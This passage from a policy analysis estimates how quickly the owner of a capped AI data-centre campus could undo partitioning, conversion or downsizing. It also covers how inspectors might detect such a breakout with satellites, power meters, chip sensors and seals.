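|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14 days | 4 days | 7 hours of work |
| 3 minutes | 43 days | 11 days | 2 days |
| 10 minutes | 144 days | 36 days | 7 days |

Crew size matters as much as the time per link, and the owner controls it. A second shift of 200 would halve the 11 days. But a thousand people might get in each other's way around 6,750 switches, and few companies keep that many trained technicians at one site.

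If each plug carries eight links, 200 technicians have only 54,000 plugs to connect and can finish in 1.4 days. The work would double if the partition left the cables unplugged at both ends. If 2% of the links failed their first test and each took half an hour to fix, repairs would add about two days for the same 200 technicians.

A partition that only unplugs cables probably delays full restoration by days or a few weeks. North Korea said it needed about as long to restart its disabled reprocessing plant, where the removed equipment had also stayed on site.

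### Removing switches, optics and fibre

An agreement could also require the owner to remove the top-tier switches and the optical transceivers, the small plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. The reference campus would have 864,000 transceivers in its top tier, one at each end of every link.

If all the removed equipment were stored in a nearby warehouse, the owner would have to bring it back, mount the switches and reconnect the cables. At an assumed four hours of labour per switch, 200 technicians would need about two weeks for the 6,750 switches. Including the cabling, restoration would take about 24 days.

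If the owner had to destroy the parts or send them abroad, it could restore the campus only after a supplier delivered new ones. That could take weeks or many months, depending on the supplier's stock and whether governments had told it to refuse the order. The owner's loss would be modest. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* prices a switch of this capacity at about $20,000, so 6,750 of them would cost $135 million before optics, or about 1% of the value of the campus's chips.

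An owner might rejoin a campus before a supplier could deliver new switches, by taking switches from its other data centres. Large companies own many similar switches. Microsoft says it uses ordinary Ethernet equipment to avoid depending on a single supplier, and Meta has introduced switches of the same capacity built on chips from Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia. Inspectors would therefore need to count spare switches and optics across the company, to avoid a repeat of Iran's uncounted spare tubes at Arak.

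Removing the fibre between buildings would add more delay. ZenML's *Scaling Network Infrastructure to Support AI Workload Growth at Hyperscale* reports that Meta needs hundreds of thousands of fibre pairs to connect major sites up to 10 kilometres apart, because each pair carries only one connection. At the reference campus, 432,000 pairs would fill 1,000 cables of 432 pairs each. Ten crews, each pulling and joining two cables a day through the existing underground pipes, would need 50 days. If the pipes were gone too, the owner would have to dig trenches and perhaps get permits, which could take six months. These times also rest on assumptions. A campus with all ten parts under one roof would have no cables between buildings to remove.

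Separate power and control systems would probably delay rejoining less than their cost suggests. Each part keeps enough electricity for all its accelerators, so the owner doesn't need to join the power supplies to train on all ten parts. The main electrical difficulty is that accelerators in one large run tend to start and stop together, which makes the site's power use swing. Microsoft limits these swings with energy storage, power limits on the GPUs, and software that fills idle moments with extra work. An owner who had lost the storage could still use the other two methods. Separate control systems would have to be merged before one scheduler could run the whole campus. Merging them might take days or weeks if one company operated every part, and much longer if the parts had different owners.

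### Rejoining only some of the links

Developers may not need to restore the top tier fully to do a training run. It was sized for every accelerator to communicate at full speed, but developers can keep most of the traffic inside each part by having each part train on its own share of the data and exchange only its combined result with the others.

Epoch AI applied this arrangement to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run on 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion weights, far more than any known today. Each training step would take about 5 seconds, after which the sites would combine their results. With connections of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, combining them would take about 0.22 seconds, so the run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site.

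Each of those 6-petabit connections equals 7,500 links of 800 gigabits. Ten parts arranged in a ring would need ten connections, or 75,000 links, which is about a sixth of the reference campus's top tier. The crew of 200 could plug in those links within two days. The owner could then start a run at nearly full efficiency with nine days of cabling still to do, much as North Korea ran its reactor without rebuilding the cooling tower.

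Experience with linked sites is consistent with a small loss of speed. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training* reports that Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of single-site speed. A 4% loss would lengthen the smaller example run on the reference campus from 13 days to 14, and the larger from 134 to 140. Linking two sites is easier than linking ten, but the parts of a campus are much closer together than those data centres were.

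Microsoft has gone further by joining its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft says its dedicated fibre network lets several sites work on one training job and finish in weeks instead of months. The article gives no efficiency figure and names no model that has trained across both sites. It quotes Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, as saying that training these models now takes more than one or two data centres. If he is right, companies will build fast links between sites for commercial reasons, and a cap on single sites would also have to cover those links.

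### Training without rejoining

All of these cases depend on fast connections, which a partition would remove. The parts would still need ordinary, slower connections to serve users and receive data, and researchers have spent several years finding ways to train models over such slow links.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in the original work, without contacting the others. The groups then average their changes, and every copy continues from the result. Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts traffic by a factor of 500, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns a little less from the same computation.

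Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that splitting training from one group into eight is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computation. It extends this estimate to 10,000 groups, which would need six times as much computation as a single machine. On the same curve, the ten parts of the reference campus would need about 1.57 times as much. Without any rejoining, the smaller run would then take 21 days and the larger 210.

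Later versions lose less, at least in small tests. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the groups no longer wait for each other. Each sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and sends back updated pieces. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared eight groups with ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights and found about the same test scores at every size. It also reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If that holds for the largest models, the 1.57 figure is too high, and the smaller run on a partitioned campus might take closer to 13 days than 21.

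*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than ordinary methods would have managed on those links. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. An agreement that defined a facility by its connections would therefore need a threshold well below the 25 gigabits per second in the MIRI draft.

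Separation can help a little, because a fault then stops one group instead of the whole machine. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 600,000 chips that each failed once a year. Running them as eight separate groups instead of a single machine raised the share of time spent on useful work from 69% to 94%. The gain would be smaller at the reference campus's assumed failure rate of one accelerator in five each year. By the simulation's scaling rule, the campus is equivalent to about 86,000 chips that each fail once a year, and even a single machine of 150,000 such chips spent 88% of its time on useful work.

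These tests are far smaller than a frontier run. The biggest run in the comparison, with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The smaller example run takes about 17,000 times as much compute. Other recent tests are smaller still. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that exchanges updates while training continues, without applying out-of-date ones. Its tests used models of up to half a billion weights and up to 16 groups. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which replaces exact averaging with approximate averaging, used models of up to about a billion weights.

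Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models, but concluded that frontier-scale training this way is probably feasible. It considered gathering enough chips the harder problem for the small companies attempting it, and the owner of a partitioned campus already has the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs on distant sites under one coordinator from runs without one. A run on a partitioned campus with a single owner is the first kind, which is easier.

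The table combines the restoration estimates with this possibility. In the middle columns, the owner waits until the whole campus is rejoined before training. In the last two columns, all ten parts train together from day 0 at the efficiency implied by Epoch AI's curve, then switch to full efficiency once the fabric is restored. The 90 days for replacement parts and 180 days for new trenches are assumptions.

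| What the partition removed | Restoration time | Smaller run, waiting | Larger run, waiting | Smaller run, no waiting | Larger run, no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ports switched off) | Hours | Day 14 | Day 134 | Day 13 | Day 134 |
| Cables unplugged | 11 days | Day 24 | Day 145 | Day 17 | Day 138 |
| Switches and optics, stored nearby | 24 days | Day 38 | Day 158 | Day 21 | Day 143 |
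| Switches and optics, destroyed | 90 days | Day 103 | Day 224 | Day 21 | Day 167 |
| Fibre and its underground pipes | 180 days | Day 193 | Day 314 | Day 21 | Day 199 |

If low-communication training works at this scale, even the most severe partition delays the smaller run by only about a week, though the severe cuts still add one to two months to the larger run. If such training doesn't work, destroying the switches adds three months to either run. The value of an expensive partition depends mostly on which of these is true. Nobody has tested low-communication training at the relevant size, but the small-scale results so far suggest it would work, which would help the owner.

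### Bandwidth limits between small groups of chips

A partition into ten parts leaves each with 43,200 accelerators, which is plenty for training. Other proposals divide the hardware much more finely, so that the groups can serve models but can't usefully train together. Kulp and colleagues proposed a "Fixed Set" in 2024, a small set of chips with fast links to each other that the owner can't easily network with other chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips whose outside connection is fast enough for text to and from users but too slow for training updates. They think governments could implement this with minor changes to existing technology and without reading the owner's code, as long as inspectors had physical access.

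The limit works because copies of a model can serve users independently. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare the data traffic needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. In training, each copy would send and receive about 1.3 terabytes at every step, or roughly 100 billion bytes a second. A group of 72 GPUs serving the model would need about 1.4 million bytes a second.

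Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100-gigabit link, and measured the traffic between the machines under different kinds of work.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, two language models | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Training with DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15–0.2 gigabytes a second |
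| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes a second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes a second |

DiLoCo cut the total traffic of a training run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still hundreds of times larger than the peaks from image generation. The researchers propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second, and all their serving workloads stayed within it once the model had loaded. At that speed, a full set of updates for a model with two trillion weights, which is 4 terabytes, would take 46 days to reach a rack. Loading the model would take just as long, so inspectors would need a way to let approved models through.

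The exact figure would have to change for modern hardware. The researchers estimate that a 72-GPU group serving DeepSeek-R1 needs slightly more than 1 megabyte a second. The test was also very small, using four older GPUs and models that fit on one or two of them. The monitoring software ran on machines that the owner would control, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say this version is not secure enough for real use. They are fairly confident in the overall conclusion but less confident in the details.

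Breakout is very slow while a limit of this kind is in force. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable limit would slow training about a hundredfold, which would stretch the smaller run on the reference campus to 3.7 years and the larger to 37 years. To finish sooner, the owner would have to remove the limit, so breakout time depends on how the limit was built. If it is a software setting, the owner can lift it within hours and finish the smaller run in about two weeks. Another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits each tray of chips with separate hardware. The reference campus has 108,000 trays, at 18 per rack. If replacing the hardware took half an hour per tray, 200 technicians would need 27 days.

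Cutting the cables that leave each rack would divide the campus even more finely, into 6,000 pieces of fewer than 128 chips each. The four-tier fabric assumed here has 432,000 of these cables, the same number as in its top tier, so reconnecting them would also take 11 days. Epoch AI's curve implies that training across 6,000 groups takes about 5.5 times as much computation. Without rejoining, the smaller run would therefore take 73 days even with adequate links, compared with 21 for ten parts, and the larger run would take two years. Nobody has tested anything close to 6,000 groups, so these figures are very rough.

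A drawback of the finer partition is that no part of the campus could do even the training that a 100-megawatt site may lawfully do. In effect, it converts the campus to serving and adds a physical barrier, which is weaker against some kinds of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the gap in traffic exists mainly in pretraining. Reinforcement learning consists largely of serving, so a bandwidth limit may slow it much less than a hundredfold.

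## How fast could a downsized campus be refilled?

Downsizing takes most of a campus's accelerators out of use, whereas partition and conversion leave them all running. The owner of a downsized campus therefore has to bring the accelerators back or buy others before the whole campus can train. The reference campus would lose 5,400 of its 6,000 racks, or 388,800 accelerators, and keep 600 racks on 100 megawatts.

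Those 600 racks can finish the smaller example run in 134 days on their own, so even destroying the other 5,400 cannot delay it beyond that. The larger run would take them 3.7 years, so the speed of refilling matters a great deal there.

How long it takes to refill a campus depends mostly on what happened to the racks. The owner might have switched them off in place, stored them elsewhere on the site, sent them to a sealed warehouse, handed them to another state or destroyed them.

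### How fast builders install racks

The best-known installation times come from Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. xAI says the first 100,000 GPUs took 122 days and the next 100,000 took 92. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

Each Colossus rack held 64 GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs filled about 1,560 racks. That averages 17 racks a day over 92 days, or 82 a day over 19 days. At those rates, 5,400 racks would take 318 or 66 days.

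Both rates are imperfect measures of installation work. The 92 days probably include waiting for deliveries and for new power and cooling, though a downsized campus would still have its power and cooling. The 19 days may be too short, because xAI could have started training with only some of the racks in place. Both figures also come from companies with products to sell. The 122 days are even less useful here, since xAI spent part of that time converting a disused factory.

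Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites 2026 data from Epoch AI that allow a rough check. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months to build, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four. The four-month figure may refer to Colossus, which took 122 days. The 12 months include both construction and installation. If the builders of a gigawatt site installed 6,000 racks in the last six months, they would average 33 a day. At that rate, 5,400 racks would take about 164 days, which is within the range from Colossus.

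Finke uses these build times to recommend that a country give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement. The recommendation is based on a rival that has acquired chips and is starting to build somewhere to put them, but the owner of a downsized campus already has the building.

Current racks are harder to install in some ways. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts Colossus's power needs in March 2025 at about 300 megawatts. For some 200,000 GPUs, that is 96 kilowatts per rack including cooling, compared with 167 at the reference campus. An NVL72 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and is liquid-cooled, so technicians have to connect its hoses, fill it with coolant, let out the air and check for leaks before turning it on. But it arrives as one assembled unit, and a rack that has already run in the same hall should have fewer unexpected problems than a new one.

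The owner could also use more crews. Nine of the reference campus's ten blocks would be empty. If a separate crew refilled each one at Colossus's slower rate, the nine crews together would install 153 racks a day and finish in 35 days. Few companies could gather that many trained people at short notice, so the estimates below use the range of 66 to 318 days.

### Racks that stay on the site

Racks that the operator has only switched off still have their power, coolant and network connections. If a technician needs half an hour to inspect each one, 200 people working ten hours a day could inspect all 5,400 in a day and a half. Testing probably takes longest. Some chips, pumps and links will have failed unnoticed, and coolant left standing for years can corrode the pipes or grow bacteria. An owner who kept the coolant circulating would avoid most of this. One to seven days seems reasonable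 for the whole restart, similar to the four days Iran took at Fordow to restart idle centrifuges that were still in place.

If the racks are stored in another building on the site, installation becomes the slowest step. If each rack takes 20 hours of labour to move, connect, fill and test, the same 200 technicians would need 54 days, compared with 66 days at Colossus's faster rate. The fast end of the range therefore looks more realistic than the slow end for racks going back to their old positions.

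How fast a campus could be refilled depends on exactly what the agreement requires the owner to remove. An owner could slide out and store the 97,200 trays that hold the accelerators and leave the empty racks standing, with their pipes and cables connected. At half an hour per tray, 200 technicians could put them all back in 24 days. Removing whole racks costs little more and would probably at least double the refill time.

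### Racks in a warehouse

Storing the racks away from the campus would add little time to a refill. The 5,400 racks weigh about 7,600 tonnes and would fill 540 lorries at ten racks each. A sealed warehouse a day's drive away might delay the first rack by a week while the owner cut the seals, found lorries and packed the equipment. After that, thirty lorries a day could deliver 300 racks, far more than technicians could install.

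Time in storage may matter more than distance. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wrote that, as they understood it, GPUs mostly break after about five years of use. That is a guess, and heat and constant load probably cause much of the wear, so unpowered chips should last longer. But there is little experience with storing liquid-cooled racks for years.

If 3% of the stored accelerators no longer worked, only about one rack in nine would still have all 72 working. But technicians could remove the faulty trays and fill about 4,780 racks with the good ones. With the 600 racks that were never removed, the campus would be back at 90% of its original capacity, and the larger run would take 149 days instead of 134. Sorting the trays could add weeks if the owner had not tested them during storage.

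Stored chips also fall behind new ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt grew 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, after five years a gigawatt of new accelerators would do 4.3 times as much computing as a gigawatt of stored ones, so an owner who could buy new chips would probably leave the old ones in storage.

However, the old chips could still be dangerous even when outclassed. If training methods became twice as efficient each year, then after five years the refilled campus would need only about four days to train a model that once required the larger run, and the 600 racks that stayed behind could train it in 42 days.

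A halt in chip production would also make the warehouse more important over time, because the accelerators in daily use would wear out and no new ones would be made to replace them. After several years, a country's sealed chips might be the best it had left.

### Racks in another state's hands

If the racks are stored abroad, another government decides whether to return them. If it agreed, the first racks could probably be back within a month, and cargo aircraft carrying 100 tonnes per flight could return all of them in about 76 flights. If it refused, the owner would be in the same position as if it had destroyed the racks.

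Choosing a custodian for the racks is difficult. A close ally of the owner might give them back when asked. A rival would not, but it could install them itself, and 388,800 accelerators are enough to refill another campus of the same size. A neutral country without 900 megawatts to spare would be safer because it could not easily run the chips, but it would have to resist pressure, and perhaps force, from a more powerful owner.

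Plan A would also use foreign territory, but would keep the chips running there. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the United States putting nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China putting its own in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. If China detected an American breach, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia, and the United States could do the same to China's in Canada. The owner would need almost no time to switch these campuses to forbidden training, so the other side would rely on its ability to end the run.

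Forethought, a research organisation, doubts this would work reliably. A country planning a breach might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, or fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each owner's forces out of the host country and away from its borders. It worries more that the other side would not give up its own data centres to respond, since the cheating country might already have copied the new model's weights somewhere safe.

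A country could also carry out the threat for other reasons. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy comes to depend less on GPUs than America's does. China might then gain by setting off the mutual destruction, whether or not anyone had trained a forbidden model. American officials could foresee this and refuse to sign the deal.

Host countries might also object. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres whose main advantage is that the United States can easily strike them. Thezvi thinks the problem is manageable if the payment is large enough. Canada does not seem to have been chosen for its willingness to host them, and a government that agreed could later lose an election over it.

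Plan A also includes chips in what Forethought calls "cold storage", out of the other side's reach. Each country's share of these would match its share of computing before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. In 2040 the working chips would be split much more evenly, with 35% American and 20% Chinese. If the two countries destroyed each other's data centres, America's lead over China would therefore grow from less than two to one to ten to one, which gives China a reason to hesitate. The destruction would also not be final, since each side could start again from storage if it had kept halls with enough power.

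### Destroyed racks and the supply of new ones

Destroying accelerators delays the owner only until replacements arrive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, or about $35,000 per GPU. At that price, 388,800 accelerators would cost $13.6 billion. Newer ones cost more, and at twice the price the total would be $27 billion.

Nvidia reported $89 billion of data-centre sales for the three months to late July 2026. The cheaper refill equals two weeks of those sales, and the more expensive one equals four weeks.

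Other customers have already ordered most of that production, so an ordinary buyer could wait many months, but a government could move the campus to the front of the queue. We assume a 90-day wait for the first delivery, which falls between these two cases. A Chinese owner would probably wait much longer, because American export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell to China, and Chinese factories make far fewer advanced chips.

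The table combines these waits with the installation rates. It assumes the owner trains on the 600 remaining racks from day 0 and adds the rest as technicians install them, at 17 to 82 racks a day. If the chips come from abroad, the first arrive after a month.

| What happened to the 5,400 racks | Slowest step | Restoration time | Smaller run ends | Larger run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off in place | Testing | 1–7 days | Day 14–17 | Day 134–137 |
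| Stored on site | Installation | 66–318 days | Day 38–68 | Day 164–274 |
| Sealed warehouse | Installation | 73–325 days | Day 43–73 | Day 170–281 |
| Abroad, custodian returns them | Installation | 96–348 days | Day 62–87 | Day 191–301 |
| Destroyed, new chips on sale | Installation or delivery | 156–408 days | Day 109–121 | Day 245–354 |
| Destroyed or withheld, no new chips | Supply | No refill | Day 134 | 3.7 years |

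At the slow installation rate, most of the difference comes from moving the racks out of their places. If new chips are on sale, destroying the racks delays the larger run by only about 80 days more than storing them on site, at either rate. If the destroyed hardware is worth $13.6 billion, each extra day of delay costs $170 million.

With no new chips, the delay for the larger run grows from months to years. An agreement that requires accelerators to be destroyed but lets factories keep selling to the same owner therefore imposes most of the burden of one that also stops sales, while providing only a small part of the benefit.

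Controlling the supply of AI chips looks feasible because few companies design or make them. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei as examples of designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as manufacturers. Under Plan A, these companies could sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from the US and China would watch the factories. The post calls this part easy, but keeping such an order in force against companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly sales would be harder than issuing it. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips.

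The owner could still take accelerators from its other sites. Nine compliant 100-megawatt sites together hold as many as the campus lost. Moving the accelerators would not increase the country's total computing power, and the owner might not need to move them if it could train a model across the sites over long-distance links.

If the rules on sales broke down, the length of a pause would depend on the factories. Forethought argues that destroying data centres achieves little unless the factories are destroyed too, because a country could otherwise rebuild quickly. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion proposes that governments carry out the destruction at the start of an agreement instead of as a punishment. They would destroy many of the existing GPUs, the advanced chip factories, the machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment for making those machines, and would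 disperse the teams that know how to use them. The commenter expects rebuilding the industry and training leading models again to take 10 to 20 years after that. Scher and colleagues had guessed a decade or more.

Some evidence suggests that a determined country could be faster. Another commenter cites a Reuters report that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, completed a prototype in China in 2025. It had not yet made a working chip, and the Chinese government's target for that was 2028. The commenter dates the effort to about 2019, so it would take about nine years if China meets the target. But China could hire people who had built such machines before and buy many of the parts, so its timeline is weak evidence of how long it would take to start over after every supplier had closed.

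Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. He argued that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs could gain a lot if rivals had almost no legal data centres, but would gain little if they had vast ones. The first commenter thought such a project unlikely because both governments would have just shown how much they feared AI. The commenter also expected hidden GPUs to wear out without replacements.

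### Removing the power and cooling too

All these estimates assume that the empty halls keep their full supply of power and cooling. An agreement could also remove that supply, and for the larger run, removing it might delay the owner longer than destroying the chips would.

Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in the mid-2020s buyers commonly waited two years or more. If the owner gave up the transformers for 900 of the campus's 1,000 megawatts and replacements took two years, the 600 racks that still had power would by then have done as much training as the full campus could do in 73 days. If the other racks were installed and ready, the larger run would end on about day 791. It would end between day 245 and day 354 if the chips had been destroyed instead and new ones were on sale. Ten transformers at an assumed $5 million each would cost $50 million, less than half a per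 cent of the price of the accelerators, and the owner could sell the transformers to a utility.

This measure is weak because electricity can come from elsewhere. A large company might own spare transformers or take some from another site. It could also generate power at the campus, as xAI did with gas turbines at Colossus before the site had a full grid connection. New large turbines had long waiting times too, but smaller ones can arrive on trailers.

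Owners already have strong commercial reasons to find such workarounds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double the usual American power price to open a year sooner. At the same rate, a year's delay would cost a 900-megawatt campus about $4.5 billion. A government that had decided to break an agreement would care even less about the price of electricity. Inspectors would therefore have to track generators and spare transformers as well as chips.

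Cooling equipment is probably quicker to replace. If new pumps, chillers and heat exchangers took nine months and arrived together, the larger run would end on about day 377. In practice they would arrive in batches, and the owner could rent some chillers in the meantime, so the delay would be shorter.

The owner might also surrender the right to draw 900 megawatts from the grid. A company acting alone could then wait years to get it back, since new projects often get stuck in permitting and connection queues. The wait would depend on the country. The Carnegie Endowment finds that major projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and that Germany has the longest timelines of the countries it compares.

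A queue is a legal obstacle, though, so a government could order the utility to reconnect the campus at once if the lines and substation were still there. The order would be harder to carry out if the utility had since promised the electricity to other customers. Nine hundred megawatts is enough for several hundred thousand homes, so without spare generation, someone else would have to lose power before the racks could start.

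## How soon would other parties notice?

Restoring 900 megawatts to an empty hall would be hard to miss, but starting a forbidden run on a converted campus would change almost nothing visible from outside the fence. Detection time therefore depends on which reversal the owner attempts and what monitoring equipment the agreement lets other parties install.

### The signs of each reversal

A grandfathered or converted campus gives the fewest signs of a breakout. No racks move and no crews arrive, and if the campus was busy serving users, it was already drawing most of its gigawatt of power. But its network traffic changes, and so does the pattern of its power use from second to second.

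Rejoining a partitioned campus also leaves total power about the same, because every accelerator was already running. If partitioning only involved switching off ports, an operator can switch them back on from a desk. If cables were removed, a crew of 200 has to work inside the halls for about 11 days, and any missing switches have to be brought in through the gate. Replacing the pipes between buildings means months of open trenches.

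Refilling a downsized campus is the most visible reversal. The racks returning from a warehouse would fill 540 lorries. Each rack adds about 167 kilowatts to the site's demand, so installing 17 to 82 racks a day would raise demand by 2.8 to 13.7 megawatts a day. A site that started at 100 megawatts would be 10% over the cap within one to four days of switching on the first returned racks. If the racks had been left in place, they could add all 900 megawatts within a week.

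### Satellite and thermal images

Other parties can observe a campus by satellite without the owner's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres as small as about 10 megawatts, far smaller than the reference campus. But other parties already know where a capped campus is, and need to know whether it has changed.

Ordinary satellite images show construction well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that companies' announcements and building permits did not always match what was visible on the ground. Images are less useful for showing how heavily a site is being used. Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling units and fans visible from above, and according to Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, these estimates can be off by a factor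 of two. They also count installed cooling whether or not it is running, so a downsized campus that kept its chillers would look like a gigawatt site both before and after a refill.

Thermal images could show the difference. SatVu (2025), a British company, released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows activity at a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the camera on the satellite that took it later failed. SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* reports that the replacement satellite became operational on 29 June 2026. In *First light, real insight* (2026), SatVu says the new satellite imaged a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the refinery's first products. SatVu sells these images and chose both examples, neither of which tests the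 images against a known load.

A single satellite can't watch a site continuously. SatVu plans to have ten or more satellites within two to three years, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. Until then, a thermal image would probably reveal a refill days or weeks after it began. The image would not distinguish training from serving if both used the same power.

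### Power meters

A meter on the site's power supply could in some cases distinguish training from serving, because the power use of a large training run swings regularly. It drops by about 30% whenever the accelerators exchange results, roughly once a second. Serving doesn't produce this regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as hardware heats up or slows down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector instead cuts a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of recordings of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of recordings that contained no training. It needs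 at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the recordings into a single test that wrongly flags about one compliant site in a thousand. This test took longer to detect disguised training. With the most effective disguise they tried, it flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation. The same increase on the reference campus would lengthen the smaller run from 13 days to 26 and the larger from 134 to 259.

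All the power data was simulated. The detector detects a regular rhythm in power use, which some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts, can also produce. Energy storage that smooths a site's power draw for the grid can hide the rhythm unless the meter sits between the storage and the racks.

The detector also can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one. It suits a campus converted to serving, where any large training run is a breach. It is much less useful on a grandfathered campus that may still do some training, or on a partitioned campus where each part may train by itself.

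Measuring total electricity use would not solve this problem, because the energy needed per operation varies so much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power record could not rule out. With the power record alone, the figure was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because chips do more operations per second in less precise number formats. With the strictest additional checks, the figure fell to 5.9%. On the reference campus, 5.9% of peak capacity would be enough for the smaller run in 91 days if all of it went into training.

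Sensors on individual chips are faster. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a program to recognize permitted work. The program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier classifiers, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), were 97% and 98% accurate on undisguised work but less accurate on some disguised work.

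One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but across 432,000 accelerators it would mean about 49,000 an hour. Inspectors could instead put probes on 1,000 random accelerators and expect about 114 false alarms an hour. A run across the whole campus would set off nearly all 1,000 at once, so it should still stand out. Nobody has tried the method on more than one chip, and Kimpson found that it can miss training if the recordings of permitted work are faulty.

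### Seals, counts and location checks

Stored racks and disconnected cables are easier to monitor than running chips because nothing about them should change. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. One model is the IAEA's camera system, which uses housings that reveal tampering. The IAEA's cameras are not for sale, but commercial ones with some of the same security features are. A live camera or an electronic seal can raise an alarm within minutes, while a seal that someone has to examine in person raises none until the next visit.

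Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. How soon inspectors would notice added racks depends on how often they visit. With monthly visits, an owner refilling at 82 racks a day could install nearly 2,500 racks between counts.

Inspectors can detect missing racks by checking a random sample of positions. If 600 of the 5,400 stored racks are gone, checking 26 positions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 54 are gone, the same chance requires about 290 checks. Inspectors also have to confirm that the equipment works. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro passed off dummy servers with copied labels as real ones.

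Inspectors could pick chips at random by serial number and ask the owner to send them in within 24 to 48 hours, instead of travelling to the site. This is a new idea for chips. It would work better for chips in use than for chips in sealed racks, where each request would mean breaking a seal.

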